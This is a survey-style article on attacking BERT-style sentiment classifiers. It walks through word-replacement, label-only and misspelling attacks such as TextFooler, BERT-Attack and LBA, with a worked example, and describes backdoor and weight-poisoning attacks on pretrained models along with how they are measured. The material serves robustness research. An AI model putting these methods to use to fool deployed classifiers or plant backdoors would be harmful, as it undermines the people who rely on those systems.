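# Testing BERT-Style Sentiment Classifiers Against Adversarial Text and Poisoned Data

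## The classifier, the datasets and what counts as an attack

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The task is older than the models that now dominate it, and Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, already treated "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" labelling as its ordinary form. A standard tool today is the encoder classifier, which combines a neural network such as BERT, which its makers have pretrained on a large body of general text, with a small output layer. A user adds this layer and then trains the whole network on labelled reviews.

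BERT-style sentiment classifiers often score above 90% on ordinary reviews, but that figure is a poor guide to how they perform when someone is trying to make them fail. Changing a few words of a review can reverse the classifier's label even though a reader would see the same opinion, and a little tampering with the training data can produce a classifier that works normally until a chosen word appears. Researchers have tested for both kinds of failure mostly on the same few review collections, and their results depend heavily on which version of the data they used, what they let the attacker do and how they counted successful attacks.

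### From a review to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the design that most of this work attacks. A program first cuts the text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". The program also puts a special classification token in front of every text.

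Each token then gets a vector of numbers, its embedding, which has 768 entries in the smaller "base" version of BERT. The embedding is the sum of three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input "sentences" it belongs to (a whole review counts as one). BERT learned vectors for only 512 positions, so anyone classifying a longer review has to shorten or split it.

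These vectors pass through 12 layers, or 24 in the large version, whose central operation is self-attention. For each token i, a layer computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every token j in the text, based on how well the two tokens' vectors match after a learned transformation. The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer then sums aᵢⱼvⱼ over all j, where vⱼ is another learned transformation of token j's vector, and combines the result with token i's own vector. Each layer of the base model runs 12 of these attention computations, called "heads", in parallel. After a few layers, the vector for "good" in "not good" differs from the vector for "good" in "very good" because each includes information from the tokens on both sides.

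For classification only one of the final vectors matters directly, the one belonging to the classification token. Papers call it the CLS vector; Devlin and colleagues write it C. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per label, and multiplying C by W gives one score per label. With two labels and 768 entries per vector, that is 1,536 new weights on top of about 110 million existing ones. The softmax function turns the scores z₁ and z₂ into probabilities:

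p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

If "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores −1, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of about 95%.

Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, BERT learned mainly by predicting tokens that the training program had selected, and mostly masked, in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. This stage uses no sentiment labels, and Devlin and colleagues note that C is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, the user runs labelled reviews through the network and computes the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.05 if the review is positive and 3.05 if it is negative. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights, pretrained and new, to reduce the average loss. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 texts and three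 passes over the data. Starting from the pretrained model, any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPUs. On the SST-2 sentiment test, the base model scored 93.5% and the large one 94.9%.

That loss rewards the right label on the training texts as written and has no term for what should happen when someone swaps a word for its synonym. The same is true for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later encoders that researchers fine-tune and attack in the same way.

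### Four collections of reviews

The oldest of the usual datasets, known as MR, is Pang and Lee's: 10,662 snippets of about one sentence each from the website Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. Nobody read the snippets in order to label them. According to the original README, which Hugging Face's *Movie Review Data* reproduces, a snippet counts as positive if it comes from a review marked "fresh" and as negative if the mark was "rotten". The shortcut leaves traces. Among the positive examples in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* is a complaint that a film "never took off and always seemed static", presumably from a critic who liked it on balance. BERT reaches only about 86% on MR, and labels like this one probably account for some of the gap. (Anyone downloading MR should also check the copy. The conversion script printed next to that README fills its negative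 rows from the file of positive snippets, so every positive sentence appears twice, with opposite labels, and the negative sentences not at all.)

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) used a parser to break the same snippets into 215,154 nested phrases, then had three people judge each phrase on a sliding scale. The labels therefore reflect how readers judged the words in front of them, which suits robustness testing much better than a critic's overall verdict. Readers found about a fifth of the sentences neutral, and dropping those leaves 6,920 full sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. This is one of two datasets called SST-2.

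The other belongs to GLUE, a suite of language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) put together in *GLUE*. Its development and test sets have the same sizes, but its training file has 67,349 entries. Wang and colleagues write that they use only sentence-level labels, but most of the training file consists of phrases from the parse trees. The entry with index 0 in Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, for example, is the fragment "hide new secretions from the parental units", labelled negative. Other rows, in a sample on Hugging Face, are as short as "sharply" (positive) and "sometimes dry" (negative).

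Papers still mix up the versions. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) describes the 67,349 entries as sentences. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) gives the size of SST-2 as 215,154 phrases, which is the whole treebank, including neutral phrases. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences, uses the 6,920 sentences. The choice affects results because the GLUE file labels single words and short phrases directly, whereas a classifier trained only on full sentences learns about them indirectly. A Hugging Face dataset card for the sentence version warns against comparing its scores with GLUE's.

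GLUE also keeps its test labels private, so researchers who want to score a model themselves tend to use the 872 development sentences as a test set, as *EmbBERT* (2025) does. Each sentence then accounts for about a tenth of a percentage point of the score.

IMDB consists of whole reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* has 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the README in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, negative reviews have ratings of at most 4 out of 10 and positive reviews at least 7. No film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both the training and test sets. This separation keeps a model from scoring well by memorising which titles and actors go with good ratings.

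Yelp Polarity, from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), is the largest, with 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses. Descriptions of its labels conflict. The 2015 paper counts one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the word-replacement attack TextFooler, counts four and five stars as positive. If the positive class includes three-star reviews, some reviews labeled positive are only lukewarm.

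| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 8,530 | 1,066 | 20 words |
| SST-2, full sentences | 6,920 | 1,821 | similar to MR |
| SST-2, GLUE version | 67,349 | 1,821 with hidden labels; 872 for development | about 10 tokens |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 words |
| Yelp Polarity | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 words |

The MR row shows a common split, which has a further 1,066 snippets for validation. Jin and colleagues instead used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. An attacker allowed to change a tenth of the words can change two in a typical MR sentence and about 21 in a typical IMDB review, and the longer text offers far more combinations to try.

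Sentiment became the usual test case partly because it has two labels, so a wrong answer is always the opposite label. Sentiment classifiers also take little compute to run, which matters because attacks need many runs of the model. Jin and colleagues' attack sent BERT an average of 1,134 requests per IMDB review, so attacking 1,000 reviews took more than a million. Wang and Lin ran all their 2025 experiments on a single graphics card. They left out generative language models because of the compute required and because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did worse than the encoders on unaltered text in preliminary tests. Those tests covered small models from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's large ones.

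Another advantage of sentiment labels is that a fluent reader can judge whether an altered review still sounds favourable without special training, whereas the same check on a legal or medical text would need an expert. This advantage is limited, because Socher and colleagues' annotators found many of these sentences neutral.

### What the attacker controls, and when

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For sentiment classifiers, the stage is the most useful of these distinctions.

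In an evasion attack, the attacker controls the text that goes into a trained classifier but cannot change the classifier itself. For example, someone might reword a negative review until a shop's software labels it positive.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker controls some of the training examples, their labels, or the pretrained weights that a victim will download and fine-tune. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker switches labels and leaves the texts alone. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this introduces no strange-looking text for the victim to notice, although anyone who checks the labels can see that they are wrong. Flipped labels can make a classifier worse overall, whereas a backdoor makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style. To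 use a backdoor, the attacker must first tamper with the data or weights and later get the trigger into a text.

NIST lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as the most widely studied classes. Privacy attacks are meant to extract information and do not concern whether a label is correct.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in each embedding. A black-box attacker can only submit text and see what comes back. Jin and colleagues work in the black-box setting, but their attacker receives the model's confidence scores, which make the attack much easier. A drop in "positive" from 95% to 88% shows that a change helped, long before the label flips, whereas an attacker who receives only the label has little to guide the search.

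### A formal definition

Let F be the classifier, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Jin and colleagues call x′ an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

The function Sim assigns a pair of texts a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the tester will accept. A rule that altered text must satisfy, such as this minimum score, is called a constraint. Wang and Lin instead require a distance below ε, so raising ε makes the attack easier under their definition and harder under the similarity definition.

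The first condition compares two predictions and does not mention the true label. In practice, testers attack only texts that the classifier gets right, so F(x) is the true label. A changed prediction is then a mistake only if the sentiment has stayed the same, and Sim is the only part of the formula that can check this. For example, deleting "not" from "the plot is not predictable" changes the sentiment from positive to negative. A similarity function that mostly rewards shared words will still give the pair a high score, and the classifier will correctly switch to negative, so both conditions hold even though the classifier has made no mistake.

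Jin and colleagues are aware of the problem, and their written description is stricter than their formula. A valid adversarial example, in this stricter sense, must fool the model while people still assign the original label, see the same meaning and find the text natural. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial GLUE* that around 90% of the examples from most existing attack algorithms either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too.

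### How to count

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test text. Accuracy under attack is accuracy on the same texts after the attacker has tried to alter every one that the classifier originally got right. The attack success rate is the share of those texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. The attacker skips the 10 misclassified reviews, attacks the other 90 and changes the classifier's prediction on 72 of them, leaving 18 correct. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 18%, and the attack success rate is 72/90, or 80%. Dividing by all 100 reviews instead would give a success rate of 72%. If A is clean accuracy and S is the attack success rate, accuracy under attack is A × (1 − S), so a reader can calculate any one of the three numbers from the other two.

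Accuracy under attack and attack success rate do not always rank models the same way. A second classifier might get 80 of 100 reviews right and lose 62 of them under attack. Its accuracy would also end at 18%, but its attack success rate would be 77.5%, compared with 80% for the first. That looks like a small improvement, but only because the second classifier had fewer correct answers to lose. Wang and Lin add a performance drop rate, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. For the first classifier this is (90 − 18)/90, which is the same as the attack success rate when both are computed on the same texts.

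The choice of texts also adds some noise. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset. Their BERT model scored 92.2% on the full IMDB test set but 90.9% on the sample before any attack. Wang and Lin argue for always attacking the whole test set.

A query is one request to the attacked model for its output on a candidate text, and the average number of queries measures how much work an attack takes. Wang and Lin define their average over the queries needed to achieve success, which leaves out failed attempts, and these are often the longest. If the 72 successful attacks in the example took 100 queries each and the 18 failures took 400 each, the average would be 100 over the successes and 160 over all attempts.

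Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the classifier's robustness, since a better attack under the same constraints might flip some of the remaining 18 reviews. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit. It is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and, by proof or with a stated statistical confidence, would still get right after any change within a stated set, such as replacing words from a fixed list of synonyms. A certified accuracy of 12% in the example would mean that no attack confined to that set could push accuracy below 12%, but the guarantee would not cover misspellings.

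The backdoor success rate resembles the attack success rate, and many papers use the same name for both. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) calls the backdoor success rate the label flip rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) defines it as the share of test texts that the model assigns to the attacker's target label once the trigger is in place, counting only texts whose true label is not the target.

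Suppose the attacker wants everything labelled positive and 50 of the 100 reviews are negative. The tester inserts the trigger into those 50, and the poisoned classifier labels 49 of them positive, for a backdoor success rate of 98%. The tester excludes the 50 positive reviews because "positive" is already their correct label. The same rule leaves a fairly small sample in the GLUE version of SST-2. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that the two classes make up 49.1% and 50.9% of the development set, so the success rate is calculated from about 430 sentences.

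Measuring a backdoor's success rate requires no search for each review's weak point, because the attacker inserts the same trigger into every review and queries the classifier once per text. The denominator also differs from the one used for adversarial text, since it includes negative reviews that the classifier already got wrong. A classifier with no backdoor that misreads 5 of the 50 negative reviews starts at about 10%, so the rate needs to be compared with a clean model's. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* reports a rate of 4.2% for a clean model on SST-2.

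A high backdoor success rate is thus evidence of tampering during training, whereas a high attack success rate can occur in a classifier that hasn't been tampered with. In backdoor tests, clean accuracy also indicates whether the attack could go unnoticed, because a drop would reveal it. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, all three poisoning methods in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* reached a 100% backdoor success rate, with clean accuracies between 91.5% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for the unpoisoned model.

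## Attacking by replacing words

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, is the usual reference point for attacks that replace words. Most later attacks also find the words that most affect the prediction, then try replacements until the label flips. They differ in where they get the replacements, how they search combinations of them, and how much of the classifier's output they need.

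### TextFooler, step by step

Let P(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of review x. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened review and records how far this probability falls. The fall is the word's importance score:

Iᵢ = P(x) − P(x without word i)

If deleting the word flips the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two labels, this rise equals the fall in the original label's probability, so the score doubles. TextFooler then sorts the words by score and drops stop words (common function words such as "the", "when" and "none") from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

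Next, the attack looks for replacements for the highest-scoring word. It takes the 50 nearest words in an embedding separate from BERT's own and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.) Word vectors learned from ordinary text often put "good" close to "bad", since the two occur in similar sentences. Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

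A part-of-speech filter then removes any candidate whose part of speech differs from the original word's, such as a noun replacing an adjective. Next, TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the review and runs the old and new texts through the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a single vector. It discards the candidate if the two vectors are not similar enough. Without this similarity filter, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" in a sentence about computer-animated faces. With the filter, it chose "affective", an adjective about feeling. Jin and colleagues describe the comparison inconsistently. Their prose compares the new text with the original review, but their pseudocode compares it with the version altered so far, which would let many small changes add up to a large one.

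TextFooler now runs the classifier on the review with each candidate substituted in. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the review most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers P(x) the most and moves on to the next word on the list. The search is greedy, meaning it makes the best available choice for one word at a time and never revisits earlier choices.

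### One review from start to finish

Take the review "A charming and surprisingly funny film", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.97. All the numbers in this example are invented. TextFooler first deletes each word:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| funny | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| and | 0.96 | 0.01 |
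| A | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| surprisingly | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Removing the stop words "A" and "and" leaves four words, with "charming" ranked first. Suppose its candidate replacements from the embedding are "charm", "glamorous", "delightful", "lovely", "enchanting" and "cute". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm", and the sentence-similarity filter removes "glamorous". TextFooler submits the review with each of the other four and gets scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.66. None is below 0.5, so it keeps "cute", which lowers the score the most.

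The next word to replace is "funny" in "A cute and surprisingly funny film". The remaining candidates, "hilarious", "humorous", "amusing" and "comical", bring the probability to 0.80, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.38. The last two flip the label. "Comical" lowers the probability more, but "amusing" keeps the text closer to the original, so the final adversarial text is "A cute and surprisingly amusing film". A reader would still take that as mild praise.

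This attack changed two of six words and took 15 queries: one for the original review, six for the deletions and eight for the candidates. One change might have been enough to flip the label, as in "A charming and surprisingly comical film", but TextFooler had already replaced "charming" with "cute" when it got to "funny".

### Where the replacements come from

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), another attack from 2019, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by sense. TextFooler ranks words by importance alone, but an important word may have no synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label. PWWS therefore weights each word's importance by how far its best synonym lowers that probability, which means it must test synonyms for every word before it can rank them.

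Dictionaries and fixed embeddings don't take account of the sentence around a word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself as the source of replacements. BERT learned in pretraining to predict hidden words from their context, so a copy that hasn't been fine-tuned can propose words that fit a given position. The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it replaces each word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it. It then feeds the whole unmasked review through the pretrained BERT once and takes the most likely predictions at each position. The words are left visible in this step because a model that can't see the last word of "I like the cat" might just as well propose "dog".

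Rare words take extra work to replace because BERT splits them into pieces. If a word has three pieces and BERT produces ten options for each, there are 1,000 combinations. Li and colleagues' program uses BERT to score all the combinations and keeps the most plausible ones.

A masked language model suggests replacements that fit the context, and a word's opposite often fits equally well. The model may replace "good" with "bad" in "the film is good" because both sentences are fluent. Such a swap changes the sentiment itself, so Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attack sentiment classifiers.

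BAE, also from 2020, uses BERT's predictions to insert words as well as replace them. Its replacements can fit the sentence but have very different meanings from the original words. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) ran BAE on movie reviews in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. In one example, BAE changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one. In another, it changed "sorrow" to "humor" and "tears" to "greed".

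### Searching through the combinations

The choice of search method is independent of the source of the replacements, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, point out. If word i has bᵢ possible replacements, an attacker can produce this many texts:

(1 + b₁)(1 + b₂) … (1 + bₙ)

The 1 in each bracket is the option of leaving that word unchanged. Ten words with five candidates each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible texts. A greedy search tests at most 50 of them.

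Greedy search works well when replacements have diminishing returns, meaning that each one adds less the more words the attacker has already changed. Liu and colleagues examined 300 texts from three datasets and found only one where returns diminished throughout. In one IMDB example, replacing a word with "get" raised BERT's probability of "negative" by 2.9 millionths. After "cinema" had replaced another word, the same change raised it by 4.8 millionths, which is still tiny but 63% larger. A replacement that looks useless on its own may therefore become useful after other words have been changed.

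Their alternative is a local search that can also undo a replacement or exchange it for another. At each step it tests every single change to the current text and makes the best one. They gave it TextFooler's candidate replacements and filters and ran both methods against BERT on the MR dataset, counting an attack as a failure if it changed more than a quarter of the words. TextFooler's greedy search flipped BERT's prediction on 78.6% of the reviews with an average of 128 queries, and the local search did so on 92.9% with an average of 614. TextFooler had therefore failed on about 14 of every 100 reviews only because its search missed a solution.

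Alzantot and colleagues had instead used a genetic algorithm in 2018, which keeps a population of altered versions of the review. In each generation it favours the versions closest to flipping the label, combines the replacements from two of them into a new version, and adds another random replacement. Alzantot and colleagues also used a language model to discard words that didn't fit their surroundings. A population can keep combinations that a greedy search would have thrown away, but testing each member takes queries. Liu and colleagues compared the genetic attack with local search on IMDB reviews and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. The genetic attack succeeded on 94.6% of texts with 2,257 queries, and local search succeeded on 99.3% with 665.

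In June 2026, Singh and colleagues returned to the genetic approach with an attack called GAversary. Each member of its population is a list of changes, such as "replace word 2 with 'apples'", and starts with up to five. A new member inherits each of its parents' changes with a probability of one half. The program then picks a random word, hides it, and uses word embeddings to find replacements that fit the four words on either side. It keeps the replacement that moves the classifier's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

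GAversary has no part-of-speech or similarity filter, so its replacements can be ungrammatical. Singh and colleagues write that it doesn't replace stop words, yet one of their examples ends with emotions that "cascade over per screen". They also report its settings inconsistently, giving a population of 60 for 20 generations in one place and a population of 20 for 30 generations in another.

### What these attacks did to BERT

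The table shows the number of words changed per review, calculated from the share of words changed and each dataset's average length. Jin and colleagues measured TextFooler, Li and colleagues measured BERT-Attack and the genetic attack, and Singh and colleagues measured BAE and GAversary.

| Attack and year | Reviews | BERT's accuracy before and after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
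| TextFooler, 2019 | MR | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7%, about 3 of 20 | 166 |
| TextFooler, 2019 | Yelp | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9%, about 21 of 152 | 827 |
| TextFooler, 2019 | IMDB | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1%, about 13 of 215 | 1,134 |
| Genetic attack, 2018 | IMDB | not given → 45.7% | 4.9%, about 11 of 215 | 6,493 |
| BERT-Attack, 2020 | Yelp | 95.6% → 5.1% | 4.1%, about 6 of 157 | 273 |
| BERT-Attack, 2020 | IMDB | 90.9% → 11.4% | 4.4%, about 9 of 215 | 454 |
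| BAE, 2020 | MR | 84.2% → 36.5% | 13.7%, about 3 of 20 | 63 |
| GAversary, 2026 | MR | 84.2% → 19.5% | 20.7%, about 4 of 20 | 133 |

On IMDB, TextFooler flipped BERT's prediction on 85% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. BERT-Attack flipped 87%, while changing fewer words and using well under half as many queries. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler changed ten words or fewer per IMDB review, but their percentages work out to 13 for BERT. The claim does fit their convolutional network, an older design that looks for short word patterns, where TextFooler changed about eight words per review.

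BERT was the hardest to fool of the three networks Jin and colleagues attacked. On IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to zero and the LSTM's to 0.3%. When they replaced the same share of words in MR but chose them at random instead of by importance score, BERT still got 68.3% right, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The attack's success therefore depends mostly on the scores, and so on the queries that produce them.

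The genetic attack's IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews and could easily be off by ten points or more, but the attack clearly took a lot of computation.

GAversary did much better than BAE, but the comparison overstates its strength. BAE changed a third fewer words, and Singh and colleagues did not test TextFooler, which had cut BERT's accuracy on the same dataset to 11.5% seven years earlier while changing fewer words and meeting stricter filters. The two experiments used different copies of BERT and different samples of MR, so a gap of a few points between them means little. Still, GAversary's results are better evidence that BERT remains easy to fool than that GAversary is a stronger attack. All the figures in the table also count every flipped label as a success, even when the new word changed the review's meaning.

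### What a query buys

For a review of n words, TextFooler needs n + 1 queries to compute the importance scores and one more for each candidate that survives the filters. On an average IMDB review, the scores take 216 queries, so testing candidates must account for most of the other 900 or so. BERT-Attack uses the same 216 queries for ranking but only about 240 for candidates, and choosing better replacements can't reduce its total much further.

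Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tried to reduce the number of queries needed to rank words. One method is binary search, which removes each half of the review in turn to see which matters more, then splits that half again until one word is left. In a 215-word review, finding one word this way takes about eight splits and 16 queries, and the attack must search again for the next. Deleting each word in turn ranks them all in 215 queries, so binary search loses its advantage after about 13 words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, binary search changed about 19 words per IMDB review and averaged 484 queries, compared with 425 for word-by-word scoring.

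Belde and colleagues' better method first finds the most influential sentence, narrows the search within it, and then scores the remaining words one by one. It reduced the average to 362 queries. Its success rate was 98%, compared with 99% for word-by-word scoring, but it changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. With DeBERTa, the best saving on IMDB was only from 303 queries to 295. These averages cover only successful attacks, and about 30% of the attacks on DeBERTa failed.

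An attacker with white-box access can avoid the ranking queries, because a single gradient computation scores every word. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of TextFooler modified in this way to attack a BERT classifier of Twitter posts. A2T, a 2021 attack, also ranks words by gradient. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it needed only 18 queries per MR review but was much weaker, leaving BERT with an accuracy of 59.8%.

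An attacker could also save queries by preparing the altered text on a different model and submitting only the finished version. Jin and colleagues' results suggest this rarely works between different kinds of network. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB texts that had fooled the convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. Two copies of BERT might share more of their mistakes, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

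### When the attacker sees only the label

Everything so far depends on confidence scores. When a service returns only the label, all six importance scores in the example review are zero.

Label-only attacks usually get around this by first replacing words with random synonyms until the label flips, which may take many changes. They then try to make the altered text more like the original without losing the flip. They start by restoring original words wherever the label stays wrong. One early attack then improves the text with a genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate which direction in the embedding space leads back towards the original, and HQA-Attack works through the changed positions one at a time. Other attacks begin by estimating which words matter. LimeAttack fits a simple local model to the labels it receives, and TextHacker keeps a table of which changes have flipped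 the label.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, reduce the number of queries by screening candidates before the classifier sees them. Their program starts from the randomly altered text and keeps proposing new synonyms for the words it has changed. If c is the current text and c′ the proposal, the proposal passes with a likelihood that depends on

α = min(1, π(c′)g(c | c′) / (π(c)g(c′ | c)))

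Here π is the product of two numbers. One measures quality, combining similarity to the original, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. The other measures how often changes at that position have so far coincided with a flipped label. The factor g adjusts for how similar each text is to the original. The program sends a proposal to the classifier only if it passes, but it randomly lets some weaker ones through so that the search doesn't get stuck. The method comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to compute directly.

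With at most 400 queries per IMDB review, LBA flipped 87% of BERT's correct predictions and changed 4.2% of the words, or about nine per review. BERT-Attack achieved almost exactly the same results in 2020 with 454 queries and full access to confidence scores. The two teams attacked different copies of BERT and different samples, but their close results suggest that hiding the scores offers little protection. On MR, LBA had a 91% success rate with 50 queries and changed about three of 20 words.

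Guo and colleagues also held TextFooler to the same limits, and its success rate was only 14% on MR and 40% on IMDB. TextFooler uses 21 of its 50 queries to rank words before it tries any replacements, and it must respect its similarity filter. The label-only attacks had no limit on how many words they could change, and one of them changed 31% of the words in MR. They all began with the same random replacements, so they had the same success rate, and the refinement affected only the quality of the text. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that an attacker is better off without confidence scores.

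Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, do impose a cap, and they work in the opposite direction, outwards from the original review. Their program looks for a small "pivot set" of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. To test a set, it leaves those words alone, alters others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" alone was not quite enough to keep the label, but "great" and "character" together were. Since each test uses queries, a statistical rule directs them to the sets whose estimates are still too uncertain to compare. The attack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from the same kind of synonym embedding that TextFooler uses.

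With 100 queries, PivotAttack flipped 47.5% of BERT's correct predictions on MR and 30.6% on SST-2, compared with 41.3% and 27.2% for the best of seven earlier label-only attacks. On Yelp it flipped 9.7%, the same as the best earlier attack, but changed half as many words.

These rates are lower than LBA's 91%, mostly because of the cap. Both teams ran LeapAttack against BERT on MR with a limit of 100 queries. In Guo and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews and changed 17% of the words, about three per review. In Liang and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 37.6% of the reviews and changed 5% of the words, or one per review.

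*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three label-only attacks in sequence, because different attacks succeed on different reviews. When one fails, the next starts from the original text with the remaining queries. Seven attacks give 210 possible sequences of three, from which an automatic search on MR and BERT chose HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. With 1,000 queries, this sequence flipped 44.8% of DistilBERT's correct predictions on SST-2 and 75.1% on Yelp, compared with 43.8% and 73.9% for HQA-Attack alone. A gain of about one point on 1,000 texts is weak evidence that the sequence helps against this model. The gain was much larger against a convolutional network, where the sequence reached 52.3% on SST-2 and the best single attack reached 36.5%.

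Chen and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of the words, which rules out any attack on a sentence of fewer than 10 words and permits only one replacement in a sentence of 10 to 19 words. This partly explains why so many attacks on SST-2 sentences failed. Long reviews allow more replacements, but an attacker needs enough queries to find them. Against DistilBERT on Yelp, TextHoaxer succeeded on 7.0% of reviews with 100 queries in Liang and colleagues' experiments, and on 63.8% with 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues'.

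## Attacking by misspelling, rewriting or adding text

Word replacement fails when no synonym changes the prediction. Misspelling avoids this limit, because a long word has hundreds of possible misspellings and readers can usually still recognise the word. An attacker can also rephrase the whole review or add text to it.

### What one typo does to BERT's input

BERT's tokenizer splits a text at spaces and punctuation and looks up each word in its vocabulary. If a word is missing, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest until it reaches the end.

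Suppose "charming" is a single token and someone types "chraming". If the tokenizer's vocabulary has no long entry with that beginning, it might split the word into "ch", "ram" and "ing", though the exact split depends on the vocabulary. "Charming" appeared in favourable reviews during fine-tuning, but "ch", "ram" and "ing" occur in all kinds of words and carry little information about sentiment. The two extra tokens also change the position vector of every later token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives a real example from a large language model's tokenizer, which keeps "young" whole but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg".

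Random typos do only moderate damage. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on 24,000 SST-2 examples and then added simulated typos to the test texts. At a typo rate of 40%, the texts had 30% more tokens and BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy, which would take a model from 92% to about 73%. PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image and so has no vocabulary, lost only 3.5%. But it was less accurate on clean text and harder to train. In one set of ten training runs on SST-2, two reached only about 68% accuracy.

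### Choosing the worst typo

A single-letter typo does more damage when the attacker can choose it. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, allowed four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They left the first and last letters of each word alone, as well as stop words and words of fewer than four letters, because people can quite easily read words whose inner letters are jumbled. Their program tries every allowed edit until the label flips. One edit cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. A human reader checked 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier and found that 48 still expressed the original sentiment.

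Adding a letter was the most harmful edit, and swapping two letters was the least. An attacker can make only five inner swaps in "charming" but can add any of 26 letters in seven places, which makes about 180 misspellings. BERT splits most of them into different sequences of tokens, and the attacker needs only one that the classifier mislabels. An LSTM that looked up whole words did better, though its accuracy still fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. It treats nearly every misspelling as the same "unknown" token, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try.

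The single-edit attack works even if the classifier returns only labels, but it may need thousands of queries. To add a second edit, the program needs confidence scores, because it keeps whichever first edit lowered confidence the most.

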